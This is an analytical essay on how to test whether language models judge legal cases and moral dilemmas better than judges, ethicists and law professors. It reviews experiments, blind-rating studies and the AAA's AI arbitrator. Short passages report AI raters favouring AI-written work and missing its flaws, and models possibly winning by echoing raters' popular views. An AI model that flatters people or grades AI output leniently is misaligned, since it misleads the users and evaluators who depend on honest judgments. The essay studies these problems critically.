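Bail researchers can see what released defendants did next, but most lawsuits produce no later event that shows who should have won. Some researchers therefore write a case, decide in advance what the law requires, and see who follows it. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago have twice compared language models with federal judges this way, using cases that other researchers had already given to the judges. Both times, the models followed the law more closely than the judges did. Whether the models judged better depends on whether a good judge always follows the law that closely.

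### A war crimes appeal

The first case came from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), in which 31 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. Each judge decided one of four versions of the appeal. Precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and the file made the defendant either sympathetic or unsympathetic.

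The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's character would. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendants were like.

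These figures are rough because only about 15 judges saw each defendant. If the two rates were 40% and 85%, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 15 to 75 points. A sample this small would also miss a true 20-point effect of precedent about four times in five.

For *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn gave the same case to 91 students from elite US law schools. The students' decisions depended on the precedent and not on the defendant's character, the reverse of the pattern among the judges.

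In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions, compared with 85% for the students.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary concludes that this tendency is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture, but a set of failed prompts can't show that, because different training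 might have changed the tendency.

### One pattern of decisions, two scores

Legal scholars use the term *formalism* for deciding cases by rules and precedent alone. Whether GPT-4o's formalism counts as success depends on the standard of correctness.

| Decider | Response to precedent | Response to sympathy | Score if the standard is the rule | Score if good judging allows for sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
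| 31 judges | None detected | Strong | Poor | Possibly good |
| 91 students | Strong | None | Good | Poor |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None | Good | Poor |

Even the first of these scores is less certain than it looks, because Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak. A court may have good legal reasons to reject a weak precedent, and a decider who always follows one may give it too much weight. The experiment shows what influenced each decider, but not necessarily how often each was right.

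Posner and Saran think the judges may have been better. They write that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy results (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, 2025, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*).

This is a reasonable defense of discretion in general, but it is harder to apply to these judges. If two defendants have the same legal claim, upholding the decision against one and not the other because one is more likable doesn't obviously prevent a bad result. Spamann and Klöhn call this influence bias. The judges' written reasons don't support this defense either, because the judges may have been unaware of the influence or may have known that the law didn't allow it.

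A better experiment could separate discretion from bias by varying two kinds of legally irrelevant facts. Some, such as a defendant's serious illness, would be facts that many people think should matter morally. Others, such as good looks, would be facts that almost nobody thinks should matter. A judge who uses discretion well should respond to the illness but not the looks. If both change the verdict by the same amount, the judge is probably just reacting to how appealing the defendant is.

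Posner and Saran also argue from the fact that GPT-4o decided much as the students did. Unless students are better judges than professionals, they write, "we are forced to conclude that GPT is a worse judge". But one shared habit doesn't establish that. If medical students washed their hands more reliably than senior surgeons, the surgeons would still be better doctors, but not because they skipped washing. A robot that always washed its hands wouldn't be a worse surgeon for it. Likewise, judges may be better than students because they run trials or assess witnesses better, and still be worse at keeping sympathy out of a legal question.

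The argument would be stronger if the judges whom lawyers and colleagues rate most highly also responded most to sympathy, but 31 judges are too few to test this.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second case had a clearer answer. When an accident has ties to more than one state, the court must first choose which state's law applies. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a case in which this choice could determine whether a cap limited the damages. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case involved a passenger hurt while riding with a friend.

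Klerman and Spamann varied three things, which made eight versions:

- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule, *lex loci delicti*, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.
- The accident happened in one of two states, Kansas or Nebraska, and the people involved shared a home in the other.
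- The more sympathetic party was the plaintiff or the defendant.

Klerman and Spamann gave the judges 50 minutes and realistic materials, and registered their analysis plan in advance. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

In their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5. It reached the answer they had defined as legally correct in 100% of its runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other models did. This is some evidence that the result isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but all of these results come from the same accident case.

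The judges' 52% is hard to reconcile with another published result. According to a summary of Klerman and Spamann's article, judges followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming and less than 50% in South Dakota. If half the judges were assigned to each state, an overall rate of 52% would require a rate of only about 27% in South Dakota. A gap that large would be strong evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but Klerman and Spamann found only weak evidence of this. The two results probably come from different ways of counting, so the size of the model's lead may depend partly on how the judges' answers were classified.

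It also matters why the judges departed from the law. According to the University of Chicago Law School's report on Posner's lecture, some made factual or legal mistakes. Spamann and Klerman found that judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's modern standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule instead, which looks more like habit than good judgment. They also found some bias toward plaintiffs. In an earlier version of the article, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Some of those judges may have thought the cap was unfair to an injured person, and Posner and Saran defend departures of that kind.

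An evaluator could ask the judges for their reasons and score each kind of departure from the law separately. At a rate of 52%, about 32 of the 61 judges followed the law and 29 did not. Suppose 20 of the 29 misread the file or applied the wrong test, and nine knowingly avoided an unfair cap. Someone who approves of the nine would raise the judges' score to 41 out of 61, or 67%. The model would still be well ahead on careful reading, but its lead would shrink from 48 points to 33. If the nine were right, the model's score should also fall, because it would have applied the cap in cases like theirs.

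*Silicon Formalism* acknowledges part of this problem. It counts any departure from the law as an error but accepts that judges applying a standard may be using discretion the standard gives them. Under South Dakota's test, a judge weighs a dispute's connections to different states, and two competent judges could weigh them differently. An answer key makes more sense for Wyoming's rule, which leaves nothing to weigh once the judge knows where the accident happened.

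### The formalist reply

Some legal theorists would say judges should never get credit for departing from the law. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2025) argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written, have to welcome AI judges. Kieffaber imagines a new country in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a language model called "Judge.AI" applies them. Citizens can ask the model whether an action would be legal, and it will give the same answer if the state later prosecutes them for it.

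Kieffaber argues that textualists' justifications for their method, such as democracy and legitimacy, all reduce to predictability. People should be able to know what the law requires before they act, and on this argument a machine that answers in advance is more predictable than any human court. American traditions that would rule it out, such as the ban on advisory opinions, exist to limit human failings that the machine doesn't have. The remaining objections are moral objections to particular results, and these are "none of the textualist's business". Anyone who wants judges to correct bad results, Kieffaber says, must give a complete account of what is objectively good.

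On this view, the judges who avoided the damages cap or responded to sympathy were wrong. If legislators had wanted an exception, they could have written one. This is a serious reply to Posner and Saran, because an injured person whose judge applied the cap would get less money than someone with the same injury whose judge avoided it.

But the last step is too demanding, because people can recognize a terrible result without a complete moral theory. A legal system could also value predictability highly and still let judges depart from a rule in rare, extreme cases, as long as they explain why.

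Predictability is also a different standard from correctness. A machine that misreads a law the same way every time is predictable, and a citizen who checks in advance will learn how it will misread the law. Textualists also disagree about which readings are correct. Kieffaber cites Justice Brett Kavanaugh's insistence that courts should follow a law's ordinary meaning and not its literal meaning, and anyone writing an answer key would have to choose between the two. Kieffaber also tells readers to assume that the machine works, but current models may not. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found the models' legal interpretations unstable.

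So the formalist reply is a reason to accept the answer key in these experiments, but it isn't further evidence that a model will match the key in other cases.

### What one case can show

However often a model decides the accident case, it is still deciding the accident case. If a decider makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

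1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Suppose a researcher runs a model 100 times on a problem with eight versions, and the model answers correctly every time. The conclusion depends on whether each run, each version or the whole problem counts as one case.

| What counts as one case | *n* | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 100 | 3% |
| Each version | 8 | 31% |
| The whole problem | 1 | 95% |

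The first row suits a claim about this exact problem, but the last row is closer to the truth for a claim about legal cases in general. The second row is too generous, because a model that answers one version correctly will probably answer the other seven correctly too. To bring the limit below 5%, the researcher would need the model to answer 59 different problems without a mistake.

Including 61 judges doesn't solve this problem. Their decisions show how federal judges vary on this case, and the repeated runs show how one model varies on it, but neither shows what would happen in a dispute over a will. If a model is perfect at 80% of legal problems and always fails at the rest, a researcher who tests it on one problem chosen at random has an 80% chance of seeing no errors.

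Kieffaber mentions a larger, informal test in which the lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave a model the questions from a recent U.S. Supreme Court term, roughly 70 of them. The model often gave the same answers as the Court, and Kieffaber says that where it differed, its answers could "go toe-to-toe" with the Court's. But if the model gets credit both for agreeing with the Court and for disagreeing persuasively, it can hardly fail. Using an answer key means deciding in advance which answers would be wrong.

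The conditions may also have made the judges look worse than they are. Cynthia Norton, a chief bankruptcy judge in Missouri, says in an article with Nancy Rapoport that preparing for a decision means reading the briefs, doing independent research and talking to law clerks. Even then, she is often surprised to end up ruling the other way after hearing the evidence and arguments. The judges in these experiments had less than an hour and no hearing. Their decisions affected nobody, and no higher court would review them. Klerman and Spamann's findings fit earlier research in which the law had little influence on judges who faced no appeals or public scrutiny.

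Real judges also have other ways to deal with a law they dislike. Norton describes following the law while "hold[ing] my nose", and adding a critical footnote, urging the higher court to reconsider, or warning the lawyers early that they should settle. In an experiment that offers only two verdicts, a judge with doubts about the law can only follow it or break it.

Training data may have helped the models. Spamann and Klöhn published their war crimes study in 2016, and a version of the accident study has been public since January 2021, so the training data for both GPT-4o and GPT-5 could have included descriptions of the cases. The first experiment provides some evidence against simple recall. The original study found that sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o didn't predict this when Posner and Saran asked it how a panel would rule. To test for recall in the accident case, a researcher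 could write a new dispute with different states and check whether the score is still perfect.

Finally, other irrelevant factors, such as skilled legal argument, could still sway a model that ignores how likable a defendant is, as they did the models in the Irish study.

### What the American Arbitration Association has published

Private arbitration already uses a system of this kind. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that runs arbitrations, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who agree to have their case decided on documents alone. Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* says the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The parties check the AI's summaries of their claims. The AI then drafts an award, which the parties don't see. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues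 the final award.

The AAA's web page *AI Arbitrator* reports savings of 20% to 25% in time and 35% to 45% in cost. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports that arbitrators in the testing process reviewed materials 30% to 50% faster without losing confidence in the outcomes.

None of this measures accuracy. The launch statement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), says starting with a narrow type of case allowed the AAA to "test and validate the system's accuracy", but gives no results. The arbitrators' confidence is weak evidence, since people can be confident in a draft because it is well written. Their faster reviews could mean the system organized the file well or that they checked less of it.

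The AAA doesn't claim that the system is better than a human arbitrator. Its information sheet, *AI Arbitrator* (2025), gives the answer "Not yet" to the question of whether the system suits complex or subjective cases. But the AAA's website links to a Wall Street Journal article whose headline begins "AI Can Make Decisions Better Than People Do". Sellers of automated arbitration can be less modest. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) opens by calling it predictable, efficient and cheap, but a system could be all three and still decide cases badly.

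The AAA is well placed to produce better evidence. It could count how often arbitrators change the drafted result, although a low rate might only mean that they tend to accept the drafts they are given. A stronger test would randomly select some cases and have two arbitrators decide each one separately without seeing the draft. If the two arbitrators agree on the winner in 85% of cases, and the draft agrees with each of them in 84%, the system predicts an arbitrator's decision about as well as another arbitrator does. This is the most natural claim to test, because the AAA trained the system to reproduce past awards. Showing that the drafts are better than the arbitrators' decisions would require another standard.

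### Designing an adequate legal test

An adequate test would use many different disputes. Running a model three times on each of 100 disputes reveals far more about it than running it 300 times on one. The disputes should be new, and the judges should have the same time and clerks they have at work.

Before anyone sees a verdict, lawyers who disagree about judging would each assess every dispute separately. The group could include, for example, three textualists and three lawyers who think judges should sometimes depart from a rule to avoid injustice. Each lawyer would say what the law requires in that dispute and whether a judge should do it. A dispute is clear if they all give the same answers, and contested if they disagree on either point. The evaluator should record which point they disagree on.

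Suppose 70 of 100 disputes are clear. In the other 30, the markers agree on what the rule requires, but the textualists would follow it and the others would not. The results might look like this:

| | System | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Clear disputes decided correctly (of 70) | 68 | 63 |
| Contested disputes in which the decider followed the rule (of 30) | 29 | 15 |
| Total score with the textualists' answer key | 97 | 78 |
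| Total score with the other markers' answer key | 69 | 78 |

The system leads by 19 points with one answer key and trails by nine with the other. Only its five-point lead on clear disputes is the same under both, so only that lead could support a superiority claim everyone in the group would accept. For the contested disputes, the evaluator should report how often the system and the humans each followed the rule, without calling either choice correct.

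Where the markers disagree about what the law requires, the evaluator should report which reading each model adopts, because models may differ. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* argues that choosing a model for legal work amounts to choosing among competing philosophies of contract, and recommends checking important advice against several systems. A court that replaced many judges with one model would apply a single reading in every case, in place of the judges' mixture of views.

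The test should also include disputes in which even the textualists would depart from the literal wording, perhaps because of an obvious drafting mistake. Posner and Saran's cases could help identify a decider who departs from the law too easily, but they were not designed to identify one who follows its literal wording when no competent lawyer would.

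## Interpreting blind ratings of moral advice and legal opinions

No answer key can settle whether a judge should follow a rule when lawyers disagree about it, or whether someone should confess a secret to a spouse. Many researchers instead ask people to rate answers without telling them which came from a machine. In several of these studies, the raters liked the machine's answers at least as much as the humans'.

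### Persuasion as the standard

Volokh makes the most ambitious argument for ratings, which relies on a blind panel of experts. He considers asking the panel which opinions are wisest or most compassionate, but decides to ask which are most persuasive, at least for questions of law. His AI judge would write a persuasive opinion for each possible result, then choose the result whose opinion is most persuasive.

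An opinion can be persuasive and still be wrong. Volokh answers this objection by saying that if an argument persuades the panelists of a result, "that means they have concluded the result is correct". This has some force, because anyone who thinks a persuasive opinion is wrong should be able to say why, and the panel could hear that reason too. But the panelists could still be mistaken. Whether a high rating even shows that they agree with the result depends on what the evaluator asks, since a judge at a debating contest can give the prize to a speaker and still disagree with the speech. An evaluator should therefore ask each panelist both how persuasive the opinion is and whether its result is right.

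An evaluator can also test how far persuasion depends on the merits of a case. The program writes one opinion for the plaintiff and one for the defendant, and a separate panel reads each one. Suppose 70% of each panel accepts the result it reads about. If only one result is right, half of the people the program persuaded have accepted the wrong one. Reading both opinions gives a panel some protection. Volokh's AI judge also compares opinions for both sides, but it does so by persuasiveness, so the outcome could still depend on which side is easier to write a persuasive opinion for.

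A small panel's ratings may be weak evidence of persuasiveness. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates judged which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance.

### GPT-4 against the New York Times ethicist

In The Ethicist, a New York Times column, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters about moral problems. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 20 of these letters from mid-2023, including one from a man hiding a trust fund from his spouse. They first showed it one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style. This version of GPT-4 predated the letters, so it could not have read Appiah's answers to them.

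Some raters scored single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers to a letter and chose the more useful one.

| Raters | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Share of choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people recruited online | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
| 90 MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
| 18 ethics experts (academics and clergy) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

The people recruited online chose GPT-4's answer over Appiah's 60% of the time, even though the average scores were tied. This can happen because a choice doesn't show how strong the preference was. If 60 people prefer GPT-4's answer by one point and 40 prefer Appiah's by one and a half, the average scores are equal.

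Terwiesch and Meincke concluded that the experts had no significant preference, but the experts made only 110 choices. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reanalyzed the data. Their 95% interval for the chance of an expert choosing GPT-4 runs from about 34% to 75%, which is too wide to show that experts are indifferent. The usefulness scores are more informative. Across all three groups, the interval for GPT-4's lead over Appiah runs from −0.26 to 0.48 points, so GPT-4's advice probably seemed at most slightly less useful than his.

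The 2026 article also reports a new experiment with 642 people recruited online. Those who saw both answers without labels chose GPT-4's answer 53.7% of the time, a smaller lead than in the first study.

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for a later model, GPT-4o. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated its advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that the study covered 50 dilemmas and found no significant difference in nuance. In a separate experiment, Dillion and colleagues found a small advantage for a GPT model's moral explanations over those of ordinary people. Meincke and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's training data may have included some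 of the columns used in the comparison with Appiah.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. Newer models might earn higher ratings, but that would not settle what the ratings measure.

### Explaining why something is wrong

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave a representative sample of 299 US adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. Participants compared the passages on ten qualities and rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, but not as more compassionate or less biased.

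Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (*r* = −0.64, where the minus sign means a preference for GPT-4). This statistic mostly reflects how consistently participants favored GPT-4, and the size of their preference was modest. The median participant favored GPT-4 over the human in 1.4 more of the ten pairs than the reverse, averaged over the ten qualities.

The result also doesn't show that GPT-4 reached better verdicts. In the armed robbery example, both passages say the act was wrong, as nearly everyone would, so the raters were comparing explanations of the same verdict.

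### Law professors and AI tutors

A more recent study, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), had experts both write the human answers and do the rating. Sixteen contracts professors from 14 US law schools wrote short answers to 40 questions that students might ask during office hours. Some questions had a clear answer, while others asked how the law would apply to new facts or whether a legal rule was good policy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions, as did NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the course's casebook. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student.

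The professors chose the AI's answer over a colleague's 75.33% of the time, and every professor chose it in at least 56% of cases. Only the best professor did about as well as the models.

The professors could also flag answers as harmful to a student's learning. They flagged 3.53% of the AI answers and 12.06% of their colleagues'. The flags provide information that the win rate doesn't, because the professors had to choose one answer even if they thought both were good. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, but without the professor with the highest rate, the average would still be about 10%, well above the AI's rate.

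Salinas and colleagues also examined how often professors agreed with one another, since preferences that reflected only private taste would be weak evidence of quality. They compared the agreement rate with the lowest rate possible given how often the AI won. If two professors each choose the AI in 75 of 100 pairs, they could agree in as few as 50, because the 25 human answers one prefers might all be in different pairs from the other's 25. Agreement tended to be well above the minimum, at about 77% on policy questions and 65% on questions that applied the law to new facts.

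Chance is a tougher benchmark. Two professors who each picked the AI at random 75% of the time would agree in

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of pairs. By this rough measure, the professors seem to share a standard on policy questions, but the evidence is thin for questions about new facts. It is somewhat surprising that agreement was highest on policy, where values matter most. Even there, though, agreement can't show what the shared standard is. If every professor liked fluent prose, they would agree with one another for that reason.

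### Why AI raters cannot replace people

Expert ratings are expensive, so Salinas and colleagues used another model, Llama-4 Maverick, to rate newer systems. Maverick ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 first and the professors last. The researchers had first checked that Maverick matched the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. But when professors prefer the AI in 75% of comparisons with a colleague, a rater that always chose the AI would also agree with them often, so high agreement doesn't rule out a bias toward AI writing.

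Other studies give reasons to worry about such a bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI. But an AI rater gave the human reviews 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2490, in Elo scores like those used to rank chess players. On the usual chess scale, the human reviews would win about one comparison in 280,000. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the examining committee for a Polish legal qualification. GPT-4o gave AI-written work very high marks for its logic and use of the law, and largely overlooked the weaknesses that the committee found.

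Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, found something similar with moral choices. They added two more options, a compromise and a new way of framing the problem, to dilemmas that had two. People wrote the additions for some dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for others. Human participants chose an added option at similar rates, 60.4% of the time when people had written it and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. When 15 language models made the choices, the rates were 41.0% and 82.0% respectively. The two groups of dilemmas weren't the same, so authorship may not explain the whole gap. Still, an evaluator who used only AI raters would have greatly overestimated people's preference for GPT-5's options over the human-written ones.

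### Other explanations for a high rating

Human raters can rate a system highly for reasons other than good judgment, and the length of its answers is the easiest of these to control. Terwiesch and Meincke matched length almost exactly, with medians of 322 words for Appiah and 323 for GPT-4. But in Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4's passages were about 25% longer than the undergraduates'.

Polished style is harder to control for. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style. Salinas and colleagues measured features such as length, readability, structure and confidence of tone, then calculated how often the AI would have won if only these mattered. It won more often than that, so these features don't fully explain its lead. But they are only some of what makes prose appealing, and unmeasured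 aspects of style could explain the rest.

Raters may also recognize the AI. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications for moral choices written by humans and by two old GPT-3.5 models. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They tended to agree less with judgments they believed came from an AI, regardless of the actual source. When Meincke and colleagues labeled the answers by source, the share of people choosing GPT-4's advice fell from 53.7% to 46.8%. Recognition therefore probably made the AI look worse in these studies, although raters who admire AI could have the opposite bias.

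An evaluator should ask raters at the end to guess who wrote each answer, and report how often they were right. Some raters may guess "AI" because they disliked the answer, so excluding those who guessed correctly wouldn't remove the bias caused by beliefs about the source. Giving an extra group of raters randomly assigned author labels is a better check, because it shows how much those beliefs change the ratings.

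Weak human answers can make any system look good. Aharoni and colleagues chose the best passages from 68 undergraduates, but these were still a few sentences by students in an introductory course. The law professors were experts, but they were told to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. Those conditions are a fair imitation of office hours, so the result supports a claim about how professors answer questions in that setting. To support a claim about their considered judgment, the study would have had to give them time to think and look things up.

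A model may also do well by telling people what they already believe. Terwiesch and Meincke point out that developers train models on human feedback, which probably rewards agreeable answers and discourages controversial ones. Suppose 70 of 100 raters think the man with the trust fund should tell his spouse. The AI advises him to tell, and the human advises him not to. If raters choose the answer that matches their own view 80% of the time, whatever its quality, the AI's win rate is

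0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%.

An AI that took the popular side of every dilemma would keep this lead even if the evaluator added more dilemmas. The evaluator can correct for this by recording each rater's own view before they read any advice and calculating the win rate separately for raters on each side. Here the AI wins 80% of the time with one group and 20% with the other. Weighting the groups equally gives a win rate of 50%, so the AI's lead came entirely from picking the popular side.

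In ordinary use, a model may also know something about the person it is advising. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that two small models gave the same act different wrongness ratings depending on who the user was. A study that shows every rater the same answer can't detect this.

Finally, the raters in these studies don't have to live with the advice. Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked to ask the people who wrote the letters, but the letters were anonymous, so they asked raters to imagine being in that position. The online raters who compared two answers spent a median of 29 minutes on about ten dilemmas, or less than three minutes each to read a letter and about 650 words of advice, and then decide. In Scientific American's article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that the average verdict of people casually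 evaluating a dilemma is more reliable than Appiah's long and earnest thought about it.

One remedy is to recruit people who face a real decision, give each of them one of the two answers at random, and ask them months later what they did and whether they regret it. For legal opinions, the raters could be judges deciding whether to issue the opinion under their own names. Volokh suggests a similar arrangement, in which AI staff attorneys draft opinions for judges before any AI decides cases itself. Judges who sign an opinion have more reason to look for its mistakes, although a busy judge may still accept a well-written draft too readily.

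### Separating the verdict from the prose

Scientific American quotes Terwiesch as saying that a persuasive adviser can persuade you that the advice is good. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their raters judged the advice and the writing together, and call for studies that separate the two.

The simplest way to control for style and length is to have one writer redraft all the answers. Without knowing where each answer came from, the writer keeps its verdict and reasons but puts it in the same plain style and at about the same length as the others. Somebody else then checks each redraft against the original to make sure no reason is missing. One group of raters compares the originals, and a different group compares the redrafts.

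A third group can measure the effect of the writing alone. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) provides a model for this part. Its 28 expert writers and 131 lay readers compared human and AI passages with the same content. For moral advice, the evaluator could give a person and a model the same verdict and list of reasons and ask each to write them up. The results might look like this:

| What raters compare | AI's win rate |
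|---|---|
| The original answers | 66% |
| The same answers, redrafted by one writer | 54% |
| Human and AI write-ups of the same verdict and reasons | 62% |

If the effects of substance and prose are independent, their odds multiply. A 54% win rate from substance alone means odds of 54 to 46, or about 1.17, and a 62% win rate from prose alone means odds of about 1.63. Multiplied, these give odds of about 1.92, or a win rate of 66%. In this invented example, most of the AI's lead comes from its writing and a small part comes from substance.

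Redrafting has its own risks. Aharoni and colleagues note that style and content can be hard to separate, because readers use word choice to work out what a message means. Whoever redrafts an answer may mistake a careful hedge for decoration when it is the most important part. A language model may also do a better job of redrafting answers that resemble its own.

An easier check, which requires no new writing, is to sort the pairs by whether both answers reach the same verdict. If the AI wins just as often when the verdicts match as when they differ, its verdicts probably aren't the reason it wins.

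### From a high rating to better judgment

A high blind rating shows that a particular group of raters thought well of the answers in the time they had. That is useful to a law school choosing a tutor for simple questions. To support a claim of better judgment, an evaluator also needs evidence that the raters can tell good judgment from bad. For moral questions, nobody can check that ability directly.

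Evaluators can partly check whether raters miss more flaws in AI prose than in human prose by planting some. Before the test, they alter some answers to misstate a fact or ignore somebody the decision would hurt, then count how many of these flaws the raters notice in each kind of prose. In the study, professors flagged 12.06% of human answers and 3.53% of AI answers as harmful. If they noticed 90% of harmful answers in a colleague's hasty prose but only 25% in an AI's smooth prose, those figures would imply true rates of about 13% for humans and 14% for the AI. Nothing in the study suggests a difference in detection this large, but only a test like this could rule it out.

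Criticism can also help raters see past good writing. After the first round, a critic who doesn't know the sources writes the strongest objection to each answer, and the raters choose again. If the AI's win rate falls from 66% to 50%, its lead depended on raters not noticing problems in its answers. The critic should be equally harsh on the AI and human answers, which the evaluator can check by having two people criticize the same few answers.

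Another option is to replace the overall rating with a list of specific points that a good answer should cover. For *MoReBench* (2025), a set of moral dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote such lists. This makes it harder for an answer to score well on style alone, but the score then depends on the list. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the human lists broke the project's rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. They also asked models to write their own lists. According to an AI rater, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points. But lists from four much smaller models covered 81.2% to 86.2%, so this measure barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Covering the right considerations also doesn't show that a model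 gives each the right weight.

Scoring several qualities separately can reveal weaknesses that an overall preference would hide. Choi and colleagues found that AI-written alternatives to moral dilemmas generally beat human ones and did better on structural and ethical criteria. They also found a trade-off between good structure and practical feasibility. Someone who has to act on the advice may care most about feasibility.

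Even careful raters can miss an error that shows up only when they compare a model's answers to different versions of a question. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which language models tended to favor inaction and to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically the same. A rater who sees thoughtful advice not to tell a spouse about a trust fund cannot know that the model might have advised telling if the letter had asked, "Should I keep this secret?"

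## Testing consistency and reasons without an answer key

An evaluator can submit two wordings of the same letter and check whether the model gives opposite advice. This method works for any kind of case because it compares a decider's verdicts with one another instead of with a correct verdict.

With a parole file like Kenneth Foy's, the evaluator could make altered copies and see how the verdict responds.

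| Change to the file | What should happen to a refusal |
|---|---|
| None (the same file again, or an equivalent one) | It stays a refusal |
| Something irrelevant, such as the order of the documents | It stays a refusal |
| Something that counts against release, such as a recent assault on a guard | It stays a refusal |
| Removal of every fact that the written reasons rely on | It becomes a release |

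The third test also works in reverse. If the original verdict was release, adding an assault may change it, depending on how much weight the decider gives to conduct in prison. But no sensible decider would release someone because of the assault.

If two equivalent files get different verdicts in 30% of pairs, at least 15% of all verdicts are wrong, whichever verdicts are right. The tests give no upper limit on the share of wrong verdicts.

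Someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, and people disagree about some, such as a defendant's youth. An evaluator should therefore score only changes that people on all sides would classify the same way, and report the effect of contested changes without calling it a success or a failure.

### The human record

Human judges fail some of these tests badly. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag studied asylum decisions in US immigration courts, which generally assign cases to judges at random. One Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. If the two had similar caseloads, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of every 100 applicants. These two judges were extreme examples, and chance may have given one of them stronger claims, but chance is very unlikely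 to explain a gap that large.

Grant rates can also hide disagreement, since two judges who each grant half of their cases could disagree about every one of them. A noise audit avoids this by giving the same cases to many professionals, who judge them separately. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe several in *Noise* (2021). At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same customer to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, so if the two premiums averaged $10,000, one would be $7,250 and the other $12,750.

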